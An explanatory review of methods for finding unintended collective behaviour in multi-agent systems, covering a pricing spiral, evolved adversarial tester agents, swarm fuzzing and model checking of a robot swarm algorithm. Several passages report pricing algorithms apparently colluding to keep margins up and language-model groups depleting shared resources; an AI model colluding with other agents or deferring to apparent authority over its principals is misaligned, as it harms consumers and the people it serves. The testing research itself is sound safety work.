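# Searching for unintended collective behaviour before multi-agent systems are deployed

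## What is being searched for, and why ordinary testing misses it

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and respond to one another. The agents may be robots, programs that learned to play a game as a team, or language models that use tools and messages over many steps. Engineers mostly design and test such agents one at a time, but agents that each work as designed can together jam a doorway, push up a price or use up a shared resource. Researchers in robotics, software engineering and machine learning have built methods for finding such behaviour before a system goes into use. These methods differ considerably in what they look for and in how much one can conclude when they find nothing.

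*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post by the biologist Michael Eisen kept in the AI Incident Database, describes a case small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers used programs to price new copies of an out-of-print biology text. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's. Some hours later, the second's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and meant to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a price doubles in roughly three days and climbs from $135 to the peak of $23.7 million in about 51 rounds. After somebody noticed, the prices fell to $106.23 and $134.97.

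The climb is *collective behaviour*, a pattern in what a group of agents does together, described at the level of the group. It is also *emergent behaviour* because it arises from local interactions and no single agent's instructions contain it. And it is *unintended behaviour* because it went against what the sellers wanted from the whole arrangement, even though neither had written a rule against pricing a textbook at twenty million dollars. The terms do not always apply together. A mistyped price is unintended but not emergent, and swarm engineers often want emergent behaviour. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) treats it as the usual desired output of a robot swarm.

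It is hard to say which program was at fault. Against a rival price fixed at $10, one returns $9.98 and the other $12.71, as their owners intended. The failure depends on the product of the two factors, which were set by different companies. If the second seller had wanted a markup of 0.1%, that product would have been below 1 and the prices would have drifted down.

### A mismatch between the whole and its parts

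Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues turn this observation into a definition in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). A *specification* is an explicit statement of what a system must or must not do. The true specification, G, captures what the designer wants from the whole system. An individual agent usually cannot follow G, because it sees only its own surroundings and nobody knows how to work backwards from a good joint result to the right action for each agent. So the designer gives the agents local specifications L₁, L₂, … Lₙ and hopes that together they amount to G. An emergent failure is a run in which every agent meets its local specification but the system violates G (L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ holds and G does not).

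A second approximation occurs when a programmer or a learning algorithm turns each local specification into an agent that satisfies it only most of the time. Ordinary debugging can narrow this gap between requirement and implementation. But making the agents follow their local specifications more reliably does not reduce the mismatch between those specifications and G.

One of Altmann and colleagues' test environments is a gridworld, a board of square cells, with two rooms joined by a single doorway. Each agent has a target in the opposite room and observes only its own position and the target's. It loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching the target. The researchers trained the agents separately and then ran them together, as a factory might combine machines from different vendors. The agents started at the same distance from the door and took the shortest path, as their rewards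 had trained them to. They met in the doorway, where neither could pass, and neither had reached its target when the run ended at its 30-step limit. When the researchers gave the trained agents an extra waypoint, so that one of them made a two-step detour, the pair finished in 13 steps on average.

Altmann and colleagues could repair the deadlock easily because they already knew about it. They explain how to diagnose and fix such failures, but give no procedure for finding one in a system too large to watch. Their definition also assumes that somebody has specified G. In the bookselling case, each of the two shops had a local specification, but nobody had designed the pair or specified G for it.

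Failures among agents with different owners need to be described in terms of the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives coincide. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same objective choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one of the paper's experiments, two fine-tuned copies of the language model GPT-3.5 had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

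*Conflict* is the corresponding failure among agents whose objectives differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could be better for some agent without being worse for another. Their examples include a benchmark in which groups of language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up.

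These types call for different tests. In miscoordination, the agents miss a goal they all share, so a simple score will catch it. Collusion looks like success by every participant's own measure, so a tester can recognise it only against an outside standard, such as the price a competitive market would produce. The labels can also be hard to apply. Hammond and colleagues mention the fly book under collusion, but by their own definition it looks more like conflict, because neither seller stood to gain from a price no one would pay.

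### Why passing every agent is not enough

Most testing aims to confirm that a system does what its makers built it to do. Denzinger, in *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*, distinguishes this from the harder task of checking whether it also does things it should not. When a system has several agents, this harder task cannot be done by testing each agent separately.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves with a small construction that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. A sender passes a number to its partner and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own, and otherwise does nothing. Alone, both are safe on every input, since the sender runs nothing and the receiver gets no message. Together they are unsafe exactly when their numbers match. No list of approved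 agents can therefore separate safe pairs from unsafe ones. With two senders and two receivers, numbered 1 and 2, sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1. A list that allows both pairs must contain all four agents, so it also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. A more cautious list could leave out the receivers, but it would also reject harmless systems.

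The receiver is contrived, and an engineer who read its code would find the dangerous program. Franco and Gershenson's second version avoids this weakness. In it, one agent runs a harmless program and sends the output to another, whose own harmless program completes a dangerous computation that neither agent requested. They also show that if every agent has bounded memory, a computer can in principle determine whether the whole group is safe by running it. However, the number of steps to examine can grow as Nⁿ, where N is the number of states a single agent's memory can take and n is the number of agents.

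*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the assembled system over many rounds in such tests, because these failures often take time to build up. A single joint run is enough to expose the doorway deadlock, but failures that need a rarer combination of circumstances are harder to find this way.

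### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose ten agents work together and each can start in one of five conditions, such as full battery, low battery or lost radio link. The group can then start in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 ways. Trying them all takes 113 days at one second per run. If every agent's condition can change once during the run, the count rises to 5²⁰, about 95 trillion. The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* lists this combinatorial explosion first among the limits of the technique, and describes comprehensive testing as infeasible beyond small numbers of agents.

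So testers sample. Suppose they make 300 runs and draw all ten starting conditions at random each time. The more agents that must be in particular conditions for a failure to occur, the more likely testers are to miss it. If a failure needs two such agents, about one run in 25 will show it, and 300 runs will almost certainly include one. If it needs three, the chance that all 300 runs miss it is 9%. With four it is 62%, and with five, half the team, it is 91%.

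Even if all 300 runs pass, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that fails once in a hundred uses, which could mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. This bound comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, or 1% for n = 300. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need three million runs without a failure. Drug researchers use the same rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples of more than 30 and warns that observing zero events does not prove that a treatment is free of the suspected side effect.

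The rule is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A group of agents can easily break the second assumption when it meets partners that were not in the tests. Even very large and realistic samples can miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real user conversations using unreleased OpenAI models. They point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance of seeing it is about 10%.) Those tests covered only single models, and interaction between agents would multiply the cases to test.

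### The parts of a search

Since neither exhaustive testing nor a modest random sample is enough, a tester has to search. Every search needs a way to generate situations, a way to run them and a way to recognise a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out this structure for machines such as cars and aircraft. An adversary picks disturbances, a simulator turns them into a history of what happened, and a safety property sorts the histories into acceptable and unacceptable. One such property requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The search can score each history with a number, such as the distance at closest approach, rather than just pass or fail. Unlike random sampling, it can then use near misses to decide where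 to look next.

Several families of methods offer better ways to generate test situations. In learned attackers and adversarial scenario search, an algorithm rather than the tester comes up with the situations, and it keeps whatever brings the system closer to failure. For instance, Kidney and Denzinger's *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* evolves the actions of *tester agents*, which join a test to push the tested agents towards unwanted behaviour. Novelty search also generates candidates, but rewards them for behaving unlike anything found so far.

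Other methods change how the situations are run. Model checking replaces sampled runs with an automatic check of every run of a finite mathematical model, and parameterised verification extends such a proof to any number of agents. Both achieve completeness through *abstraction*, a simplified model that leaves out detail, so they miss failures that depend on the missing detail. Forecasts from single-agent tests calculate what a crowd would do from how one member responds, without running the group. Staged experiments run the real agents together in a setting as close to actual use as the budget allows.

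Recognising unintended behaviour when it occurs gets less attention than it deserves. In the other gridworld of Altmann and colleagues, two agents gather coins, and one can end up trailing its partner without collecting any, while the partner collects them all in 20 steps. A test that checks only whether the coins are gone will pass this run, but one that counts steps, or coins per agent, may not. Attackers and model checkers both depend on someone having specified the right property. Measures of emergence are meant to avoid that need by detecting statistical signs that the agents act as more than separate individuals. In novelty search, a person reviews and judges the behaviours found.

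These methods also answer different questions, and a good answer to one may be of little use for another. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* examines what a group of robots could do, given a fixed set of sensors, motors and computing power. Every possible controller, placed in a given environment, produces some group behaviour, and the aim is to list all of these behaviours. The robots do not have to be faulty, or even exist yet. Such a list may be useful early in a design, but it does not show how often the finished swarm will show any behaviour on it.

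One question is whether a particular system can fail. The agents are fixed, and finding one bad run is enough to show that it can. If the search finds none, how much that shows depends on the method. A proof covers everything in its model, but an attacker may have found nothing because it was weak.

A group of language models can produce a bad result without any collective behaviour if every member has the same bias, and testing one member would then have been enough. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the effect of interaction by keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed while they change who can talk to whom, how the incentives work or which agent appears to have authority. They attribute any resulting change in the outcome to interaction. This is less convincing for apparent authority, because a single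 model might defer to text saying that one participant is in charge even without a group around it.

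## Evolving attackers to break a team: student agents, harbour patrols and drone swarms

Adding tester agents resembles a military exercise in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Upton, Johnson and McDonald used evolutionary search and simulated agents to automate part of the red team's work in *Breaking Blue*. Kidney and Denzinger then used the approach to test teams of software agents in 2006.

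In this method, the tester agents stand in for the users, teammates or other systems that the tested agents will meet in practice. There may also be bystanders, which are agents that the engineers cannot replace or prefer to leave alone. An external learning program gives each tester agent a fixed list of actions, which the agent carries out whatever happens around it. A plan consists of one list per tester agent, so the program always scores the testers as a group.

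The program starts with a few random plans. It runs each one against the tested agents, scores the outcome and resets the system. Then it makes new plans from the better ones, either by joining the start of one plan to the end of another (crossover) or by changing some actions (mutation). It replaces the worst old plans with these. It repeats this process until a run shows the unwanted behaviour or time runs out.

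### Scoring a run that did not fail

Kidney and Denzinger's score, called *fitness*, lets the program learn from near misses. After each step i of a run, a function near(i) measures how far the tested system is from the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour first appears at step j, the plan scores j. If it never appears in a run of x steps, the plan scores near(1) + near(2) + … + near(x). Lower scores are better.

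Suppose two warehouse robots must never collide, and the tester agent is a forklift that can move north, south, east or west. Over five steps it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans. If only one of them makes the robots collide, a pass/fail score rates the other 1,023 the same, so the search has to try about half the plans, on average, to find it.

Let near(i) be the gap between the robots at step i, in floor squares. A forklift that stays out of the way leaves gaps of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, for a score of 30. A second plan leaves gaps of 6, 5, 4, 4 and 5, for a score of 24. Both runs pass, but the program breeds from the second because its score is lower. In that plan the gap widened at the last step, so the forklift probably did something unhelpful just before. Kidney and Denzinger wrote "targeted" versions of crossover and mutation that look for such a point and change the actions leading up to it.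 One change might give 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1, for a score of 18. Another might close the last gap and cause the collision, and that plan would score 5 because the failure came at step five.

The targeted versions may not be essential. Denzinger and Kidney (2006) found in *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior* that fairly standard crossover and mutation were enough to expose the unwanted behaviour they were looking for.

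However, adding up the steps can lead the search to favour plans that keep the robots steadily close over the single sharp approach needed for a collision. A plan that keeps the robots two squares apart throughout scores 10, which beats the plan that ended one square short of a collision.

### A rescue team that stopped working

Kidney and Denzinger tried the method on a team of agents that students had written for a course on multi-agent systems. The agents worked in ARES 2, a simulation of a city after an earthquake, where robots dig survivors out of the rubble. Some pieces of rubble need two or more robots digging in the same round, and the robots may belong to different teams. Two student agents and two tester agents shared each world for 50 rounds.

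The researchers ran two searches in each world, one for testers that helped the student team as much as possible and one for testers that held it back. They scored the second search by counting the survivors for whom the student team had earned points, without defining a failure. In the results below, the first three worlds are hand-built and the other three are random.

| World | Students alone | Better of two copies of the team | With evolved helpers | With evolved hinderers |
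|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Special 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Special 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

A rival can lower a team's score just by getting in the way, so a low number in the last column does not by itself prove that the team broke down. The researchers had to watch the runs to tell which had happened. In most worlds the student agents noticed that no help was coming and carried on alone. But in the first and third special worlds, when a tester agent came near, the student agents did not try to dig out survivors they could have freed by themselves. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had enough time and energy to rescue more.

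Each search ran for only ten generations of seven plans, but still took about five hours because every agent had a second to think in each round and one run lasted about 200 seconds. It is encouraging that such a small search exposed two breakdowns, though this may be partly because the target was coursework. Kidney and Denzinger also did not compare their evolved plans with an equal number of random ones, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to evolution.

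They point out that the testers were simpler than the agents they defeated. A rescue robot has to cope with every situation it might meet, whereas a tester agent only has to produce a single bad outcome. This asymmetry is the best general argument for the method. However, the method assumes that the tested agents react in much the same way each time. If they don't, the program has to run each plan several times and add up the scores, which multiplies the running time.

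### Ranking several goals in a harbour

Harbour security is harder to score with a single number. One attack may come close to the target but attract every patrol boat on the way, while another may stay out of sight but never get near the target. In 2009 Denzinger and two co-workers tested the patrol and interception policies, the rules that guide the defending boats, for two Canadian harbours. They replaced the evolutionary search with a *particle swarm*, which suits actions with numerical settings, such as a destination or a speed.

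In a particle swarm, each plan is a point in a space of such numbers, and the point moves each round. Its next movement is a weighted sum of its previous movement, the direction to the best point it has visited, and the direction to the best point that its neighbours or the whole swarm have visited. Random weights on the last two keep the points from all following the same path.

The researchers compared attacks by ranking several measures. For instance, a ranking might put reaching the target first and use time spent undetected to break ties. The search found attacks that broke the policies, including one that succeeded even though an attacker crashed along the way. The search might have discarded that attack if the ranking had put every attacker's survival first.

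Thornton, Flanagan and Denzinger (2010), in *Creating and Evaluating Goal Ordering Structures*, inserted a new measure at different places in an existing ranking and found that its position could greatly change the test results, for better or worse, though mostly as expected. A harbour that survives the search under one ranking may therefore fail under another.

All this happened in simulation. *Automated Testing of Physical Security* (2015) learned attacks on surveillance systems in simulation, then reproduced them on a small physical model. It argues for applying machine learning to the attack because applying it to the whole surveillance system gives the search too many variables to handle, while an attack needs far fewer.

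Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) built a learned adversary for teams of patrolling robots. It observes the patrol, then tries to enter the secured area undetected within a time limit. They report that it outperforms earlier adversary models against several leading patrol strategies, so it is a stricter test. Because it responds to what it observes, it is closer to the adversarial policies that researchers train against game-playing agents than to Kidney and Denzinger's fixed lists of actions.

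### Searching for the worst day's work

A team can perform badly without an opponent. In *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences* (2009), Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues evolved the jobs that a team had to do. They tested two transport agents on a 10-by-10 grid with a depot in the middle. No dispatcher assigns the jobs. Each job gives off a digital scent that spreads across the grid and fades with time, and each agent heads for the job that seems most worthwhile from its position. Each agent also leaves a short trail to warn the other off.

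A plan in this search is a list of deliveries, each with a pickup point, a destination and the time the agents hear of it. The fitness is the distance the agents travelled beyond the best known solution, divided by the distance of that solution. With four or more deliveries, the search found lists on which the agents travelled about 3.5 times as far as necessary, on average. On the worst list, which had only four deliveries, they travelled 76.2 units when 15.3 would have been enough. Again and again one agent set out for a delivery, lost it to the other and turned back.

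The factor of nearly five reflects the agents' ignorance of future jobs as well as poor coordination. The best route on that list had a single agent do the jobs in the reverse of the order in which they came up, which nobody could have planned without knowing what was coming. The designers had also built the system for a more complicated measure of quality than plain distance, which Hudson and colleagues chose partly because it made bad behaviour more likely to appear.

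The same team then tested an improved version with an *advisor*, a program that looks for recurring jobs and tells individual agents to ignore some of them. Agents that had adapted to one pattern of work could do badly when the pattern changed, so the search evolved pairs of job lists, one to train the advisor and one to make its advice fail. In one pair, the advisor learned from the first list that a particular agent should ignore jobs starting at a certain place. In the second list, a job appeared there just when that agent was well placed to do it. The agent ignored the job, so the other agent had to make an extra trip.

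A fitness score based only on the distance that the advice added did not guide this search well enough, so the researchers had to give extra credit for how much the first list changed the team's behaviour and for how far the second result was from the best possible one. With ten deliveries, five searches took 19.4 hours, compared with 8.6 hours for the system without an advisor.

The worst pairs made the advised team travel about twice as far as it would have without advice. Hudson and colleagues consider this a rather good result for the advisor, since such an abrupt change of work should be rare. But a search can only show that the worst case is at least this bad. For the basic system, five searches with four deliveries reached an average factor of 3.4 and a maximum of 4.9, so the other four must have averaged about 3.0. Most of them therefore stopped well short of the worst failure found.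 The searches against the advisor agreed more closely, with an average of 2.0 and a maximum of 2.1 for six deliveries. This agreement gives some reassurance but does not establish an upper limit.

### Tester drones and the search for new reactions

Jung, Ahad and colleagues, in *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022), flew simulated tester drones against other researchers' published drone-swarm algorithms. Their tool is a *fuzzer*, a program that tests software by feeding it a long series of altered inputs. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it makes the software run code that no earlier input reached. This works poorly for robots because they repeat the same loop, so a few tests run most of the code but show only a few of the swarm's possible behaviours.

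Jung and colleagues therefore asked what each drone was reacting to. Their tool repeats a run once for each object, whether an obstacle, a tester drone or another member of the swarm. Each time, it removes that object and records how far the remaining drones end up from where they were in the original run. If removing the tester shifts a drone by 6 centimetres, removing an obstacle shifts it by 3 and removing a neighbour by 1, they account for 60%, 30% and 10% of its behaviour at that moment. The researchers call these shares the *degree of causal contribution*.

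The shares form a pattern over a whole run, and the tool compares it with the patterns from all earlier tests. If the new pattern is unlike the earlier ones, the tool changes the test slightly to look for more new patterns in similar tests. If it resembles one of them, the tool makes a large change to search among different tests. The researchers set the similarity threshold by running the same test 100 times and taking the lowest similarity between those runs, so that the tool would not count ordinary randomness as new behaviour.

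Unlike Kidney and Denzinger's method, the tool does not reward closeness to failure, and in that respect it is more like novelty search. It still needs a definition of failure to recognise one, but a crude definition was enough. A mission failed if a swarm drone crashed into an object or another member, or if the mission took more than about twice its usual time. A tester drone crashing into the swarm did not count.

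Of 46 published algorithms with source code, only 26 would run, and only four of those both involved real cooperation and allowed outside objects. Jung and colleagues tested each of the four for 24 hours, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones. They recorded 4,684 failed runs, representing 42 distinct failures with 15 root causes. The developers confirmed all 42 failures and 34 of the proposed fixes. In some failures drones crashed, and in others the whole swarm slowed down or stopped making progress. The causes included ordinary oversights about the group. One swarm kept waiting for a crashed drone to finish its job, and another measured its progress by the average position of its members, so it could leave a drone behind without detecting it.

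The guided search found about 26% more failures than a version without the new measure, which also ran for 24 hours and stayed close to any failure it found. That gain is modest. The stronger evidence is that the unguided version still missed three of the root causes, all dependent on subtle timing, when the researchers confined it to the area where the guided search had been looking.

Each fix to the swarms removed the flaw it was meant for, but in one algorithm the fixes interfered with each other. One made the drones wait for stragglers and another made them avoid obstacles more strongly, and with both in place the swarm often got stuck. Jung and colleagues had to soften some of the settings before another 24-hour search found no flaws. Adapting the tool to a new algorithm took a graduate student 8 to 15 hours, which seems a small effort compared with the damage from a swarm crash.

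A flaw that appears only when a hostile drone interferes may never matter to a swarm that nobody attacks, but some of these flaws would probably matter anyway. One algorithm was generally bad at handling several obstacles at once, and a tester drone was one more obstacle. Wei, Timmis and Alexander (2017), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, avoid this uncertainty by evolving the swarm's surroundings, with no attacker present. They point out that people often consider swarms dependable, with little evidence or theory to support this.

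More recent tools have kept the tester drones or replaced them with other kinds of interference. *LiTelFuzz* (2024) goes back to measuring closeness to failure. Its testers write the rules for a mission in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The tool then uses *robustness*, a number for how comfortably a run satisfied those rules. In the standard definition, the robustness of a rule such as "always stay more than one metre apart" is the smallest margin at any moment of the run. A single very close approach therefore counts for more than staying moderately close throughout, whereas Kidney and Denzinger's sum can rank the two the other way round. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) searches for false position signals that make drones collide, in swarms of 5, 10 and 15. Its success rate ranged from 28% to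 100%, depending on the control algorithm and the set-up, and the searches took longer as the swarms grew.

### Who says what is unwanted

All these searches require someone to first specify what counts as failure, but testers most need to find the failures nobody thought of. Denzinger concedes that specifications of what should not happen are usually rather vague.

A symptom is much easier to describe than its cause. Kidney and Denzinger searched for runs with a low rescue score, and in those runs they found robots that froze when a stranger came near. Jung and colleagues searched only for crashes and a doubled mission time, and found 15 causes that no one had listed beforehand. In both cases people had to study the failed runs to find out what had gone wrong, so the method moves part of the work from before the search to after it.

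This reply is convincing for behaviour that damages something people already measure, but weaker where the measure is open to dispute. Jung and colleagues mention an earlier tester for flocking vehicles that counted a split in the group as a failure. One of their four drone algorithms splits the swarm on purpose, to search faster, so that tester would have counted a good mission as a failure. The reply also does not cover collusion, which no search for low profits will find.

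A search that rewards closeness to one failure also tends to find that failure repeatedly. Even with a tool that looks for new patterns, the 4,684 failed runs contained only 42 distinct failures. The Calgary group's *Bibliography for our works on using learning of behavior* lists a 2017 paper on steering the search away from known weaknesses, as well as applications to StarCraft programs, wireless networks and energy policies.

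*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) uses an AI agent to help define what behaviour is unwanted. The agent proposed 428 possible flaws in two widely used open-source autopilots. Automatic filtering and a manual check left 105 that were real and distinct. About three quarters of the proposals were ruled out, so people still had to make the final judgement. None of the 105 flaws led directly to the kind of crash that standard software checks detect. In one, a drone flew on towards its next waypoint when it should have paused.

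Each of these autopilots flies a single drone, and each command has a documented meaning that the drone's behaviour can be checked against. A swarm usually has such documentation only for its individual members, if at all, so somebody still has to decide whether a split, a detour or a long wait by the group is a fault.

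## Checking every run of a small swarm: the alpha algorithm

When an evolved attacker finds no failure, the swarm may still have one that the attacker missed. *Model checking* removes this doubt for a simplified version of the swarm. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them, and writes down a property that every run should have. A program then checks all the runs and, if the property fails in any of them, returns one such run, called a *counterexample*.

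Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this to the alpha algorithm, which uses radio to keep a group of robots together. Other researchers had already studied the algorithm in simulation and on real robots, so the team could compare its results with their findings.

### Staying together by counting neighbours

Robots running the alpha algorithm have no information about their own position or the positions of the others. Each has a collision sensor and a radio with a limited range. By default, a robot drives forward. At regular intervals it broadcasts a signal and counts the robots that reply, which are its neighbours. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns 180 degrees, because a low count suggests that it is leaving the swarm. When the count recovers, it turns in a random direction to keep the swarm from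 collapsing in on itself.

In *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile Robots*, Nembrini and Winfield describe two such robots as moving as if joined by an elastic band. Both need to turn back because they drive at the same speed, so if only one did, it could chase the other forever.

Two halves of a larger swarm may be joined by a single radio link. When that link breaks, the robots at either end will drive on if they still have at least α neighbours on their own side. In Nembrini and Winfield's simulations, the swarm stayed connected, apart from short breaks, in 85% of runs with 20 robots but only 66% with 60. Their improved "beta" algorithm makes robots share their lists of neighbours. A robot then turns back if too few of its remaining neighbours are still in touch with the one it lost.

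The designers therefore knew about the flaw before anyone ran a model checker. Dixon and colleagues tested model checking on a known fault, so their study cannot show how well the method finds unknown ones.

### Writing down "stays together"

The property comes from *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, by Winfield, Sa and colleagues. It requires every robot to be connected infinitely often, so a robot may lose contact any number of times as long as it always regains it.

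Temporal logic expresses this with two operators. F p means that p is true at some future moment, and G p means that p is true at every moment from now on. G F connected₁ therefore means that at every moment of the run, there is a later moment at which robot 1 is connected. For three robots the whole property is:

G F connected₁ ∧ G F connected₂ ∧ G F connected₃

The order of the operators matters. F G connected₁ would be a much stronger demand, that robot 1 eventually stays connected for good.

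The weaker property sets no deadline, so a robot that takes a million steps to reconnect still passes, whereas Nembrini and Winfield counted a run as failed if a break lasted more than ten calling intervals. The property also allows the swarm to split. If four robots drift apart in two pairs, each robot still has a neighbour and the property holds. Dixon and colleagues point this out, but it did not affect their results because they never checked more than three robots. In a larger swarm, a check of this property could miss splitting, the fault for which the alpha algorithm is known.

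### Fitting the swarm onto a board

Real robots can be in infinitely many positions, so Dixon and colleagues modelled theirs on a square grid. A robot that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each square holds at most one robot. A robot faces north, south, east or west, moves one square per step and sidesteps if another robot is in the way. Its radio reaches the eight surrounding squares, and at first α is 1, so a robot needs only one neighbour within range.

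The researchers also had to decide who moves when. They tried four rules, using the model checker NuSMV, on boards from 5×5 to 8×8 for two robots and on 5×5 and 6×6 boards for three. For each rule the verdict was the same on every board:

| Movement rule | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fair asynchrony: a robot may move many times in a row, but none waits forever | Fails | Fails |
| Non-strict turn taking: each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
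| Strict turn taking: each robot moves once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| Synchrony: all robots move at once | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues concluded, against their first intuition, that synchrony was the most realistic of the four rules. Real robots move at almost the same speed. According to them, robots also check their radio links several times per movement step, so two that lose each other turn back at nearly the same time. Fair asynchrony fits the fact that real robots share no clock and have slightly different motors, but in one of its counterexamples a robot goes all the way round a 6×6 board while the other stands still.

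Choosing a rule after seeing the verdicts is risky, because researchers may be tempted to blame the model for any failure they would rather not have found. In this case the choice did not make the algorithm pass, because three robots also failed under synchrony. They still failed when the researchers doubled the radio range, and when they raised α to 2.

### One run that fails

The counterexample for three synchronous robots on a 5×5 board is short enough to follow by hand. The rows are numbered 0 to 4 from south to north. Robots 1 and 2 start in the same column, in rows 0 and 1, both facing north. Robot 3 starts in the next column, in row 0, facing south. All three are connected.

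After one step, robots 1 and 2 are in rows 1 and 2. Robot 3 has left the bottom of the board and reappeared in row 4, out of range of both. It has no neighbours, so it turns round and drives north, which brings it back to row 0. By now the others are in rows 2 and 3. Robot 3 is still out of range, because it is two rows behind the nearer one and its radio reaches only one row.

From then on, all three drive north at one row per step and the gap never closes. Robots 1 and 2 do not turn back, because each still has the other as a neighbour and α requires only one. Five steps later, each robot is back in the same square, facing the same way, so the run can repeat forever. With finitely many states, any run that goes on forever must return to an earlier state, so a program can check whether a robot might never reconnect by looking for loops in which it stays disconnected.

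This failure is the endless chase that Nembrini and Winfield warned of, but with three robots instead of the 20 or 60 in their simulations. It also occurs on every larger board. Dixon and colleagues proved this for any failing run of synchronous robots that would look the same on an infinite board, with the same robots in contact at each step. There is no such proof for the passing verdicts, so the success of two robots on boards up to 8×8 does not prove that they would succeed on a larger one.

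The researchers then built a simulation of the algorithm in NetLogo, a program for modelling many agents, and started it from the conditions in the failing synchronous runs. Each time they observed a run of the same form. The simulation did not confine the robots to a small board, so these results are fair evidence that the board did not cause the failure. They are weaker evidence about real robots, because the simulated robots also moved in an idealised way.

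### Why only three robots

On a 5×5 board, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of four directions and be in either of two modes (driving normally or trying to rejoin the swarm), so it has 200 possible states. Two robots have 200² = 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million and four have 1.6 billion. Forty robots, a typical number in simulations of this algorithm, would have about 10⁹².

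This growth is called *state explosion*, and larger boards add to it. Three robots have about 134 million joint states on an 8×8 board, and 2.8 billion if the model must also track turns whose order can change. The synchronous checks took under a second for two robots and more than an hour for three on a 6×6 board.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, reduced the number of states by removing duplicates. If the whole swarm shifts two squares east or rotates by 90 degrees, the robots' positions and headings relative to one another stay the same. The researchers therefore fixed one robot's square and heading and described the others relative to it. On an 8×8 board, this can reduce the number of states by a factor of up to 256 (4 headings × 64 squares). Under fair asynchrony, the total for three robots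 fell from 134 million to 1.1 million. One check of three robots on a 6×6 board took seven minutes instead of almost ten hours, and the largest board they could check with that many robots grew from 8×8 to 16×16.

However, the failing runs already carried over to larger boards, so larger boards were not the most pressing need. Every extra robot still multiplies the number of states, and a check with four robots did not finish within the five-day limit. The team found a counterexample with four robots by restricting where they could start. A failure found this way is real, but finding none would not rule out failures from other starting positions. Proofs for any number of robots need a different technique.

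### A fault in the swarm or in the model?

When Antuña and colleagues re-encoded Dixon and colleagues' model in this way, every verdict stayed the same. They then wrote a model of the alpha algorithm from scratch, which made collision avoidance more explicit and stored how many neighbours each robot last had. Under strict turn taking, two robots on a 5×5 board passed in this model, though they had failed in the older one. Three robots passed on 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 boards but failed on 5×5.

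The passes on the small boards probably mean little. If the radio reaches one square in every direction, no robot on a 3×3 wrap-around board can be out of range. On a 4×4 board, the chase described above cannot happen because the leading robot would come up behind its pursuer. Dixon and colleagues had avoided boards smaller than 5×5 for this reason. But the verdicts for two robots on the 5×5 board conflict. Antuña and colleagues believe their model is closer to the intended algorithm, but leave open whether either model is wrong.

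They also left out synchrony, which the other team considered the most realistic rule, because it lets two robots swap squares as if they had driven through each other, which they considered physically impossible. Both teams had a point, since each rule gets a different aspect of the robots right. Dixon, in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, lists further mismatches between the models and the robots. A robot's step should be shorter than the range of its collision sensor, which should be shorter than the range of its radio, but the first models set all three to one square.

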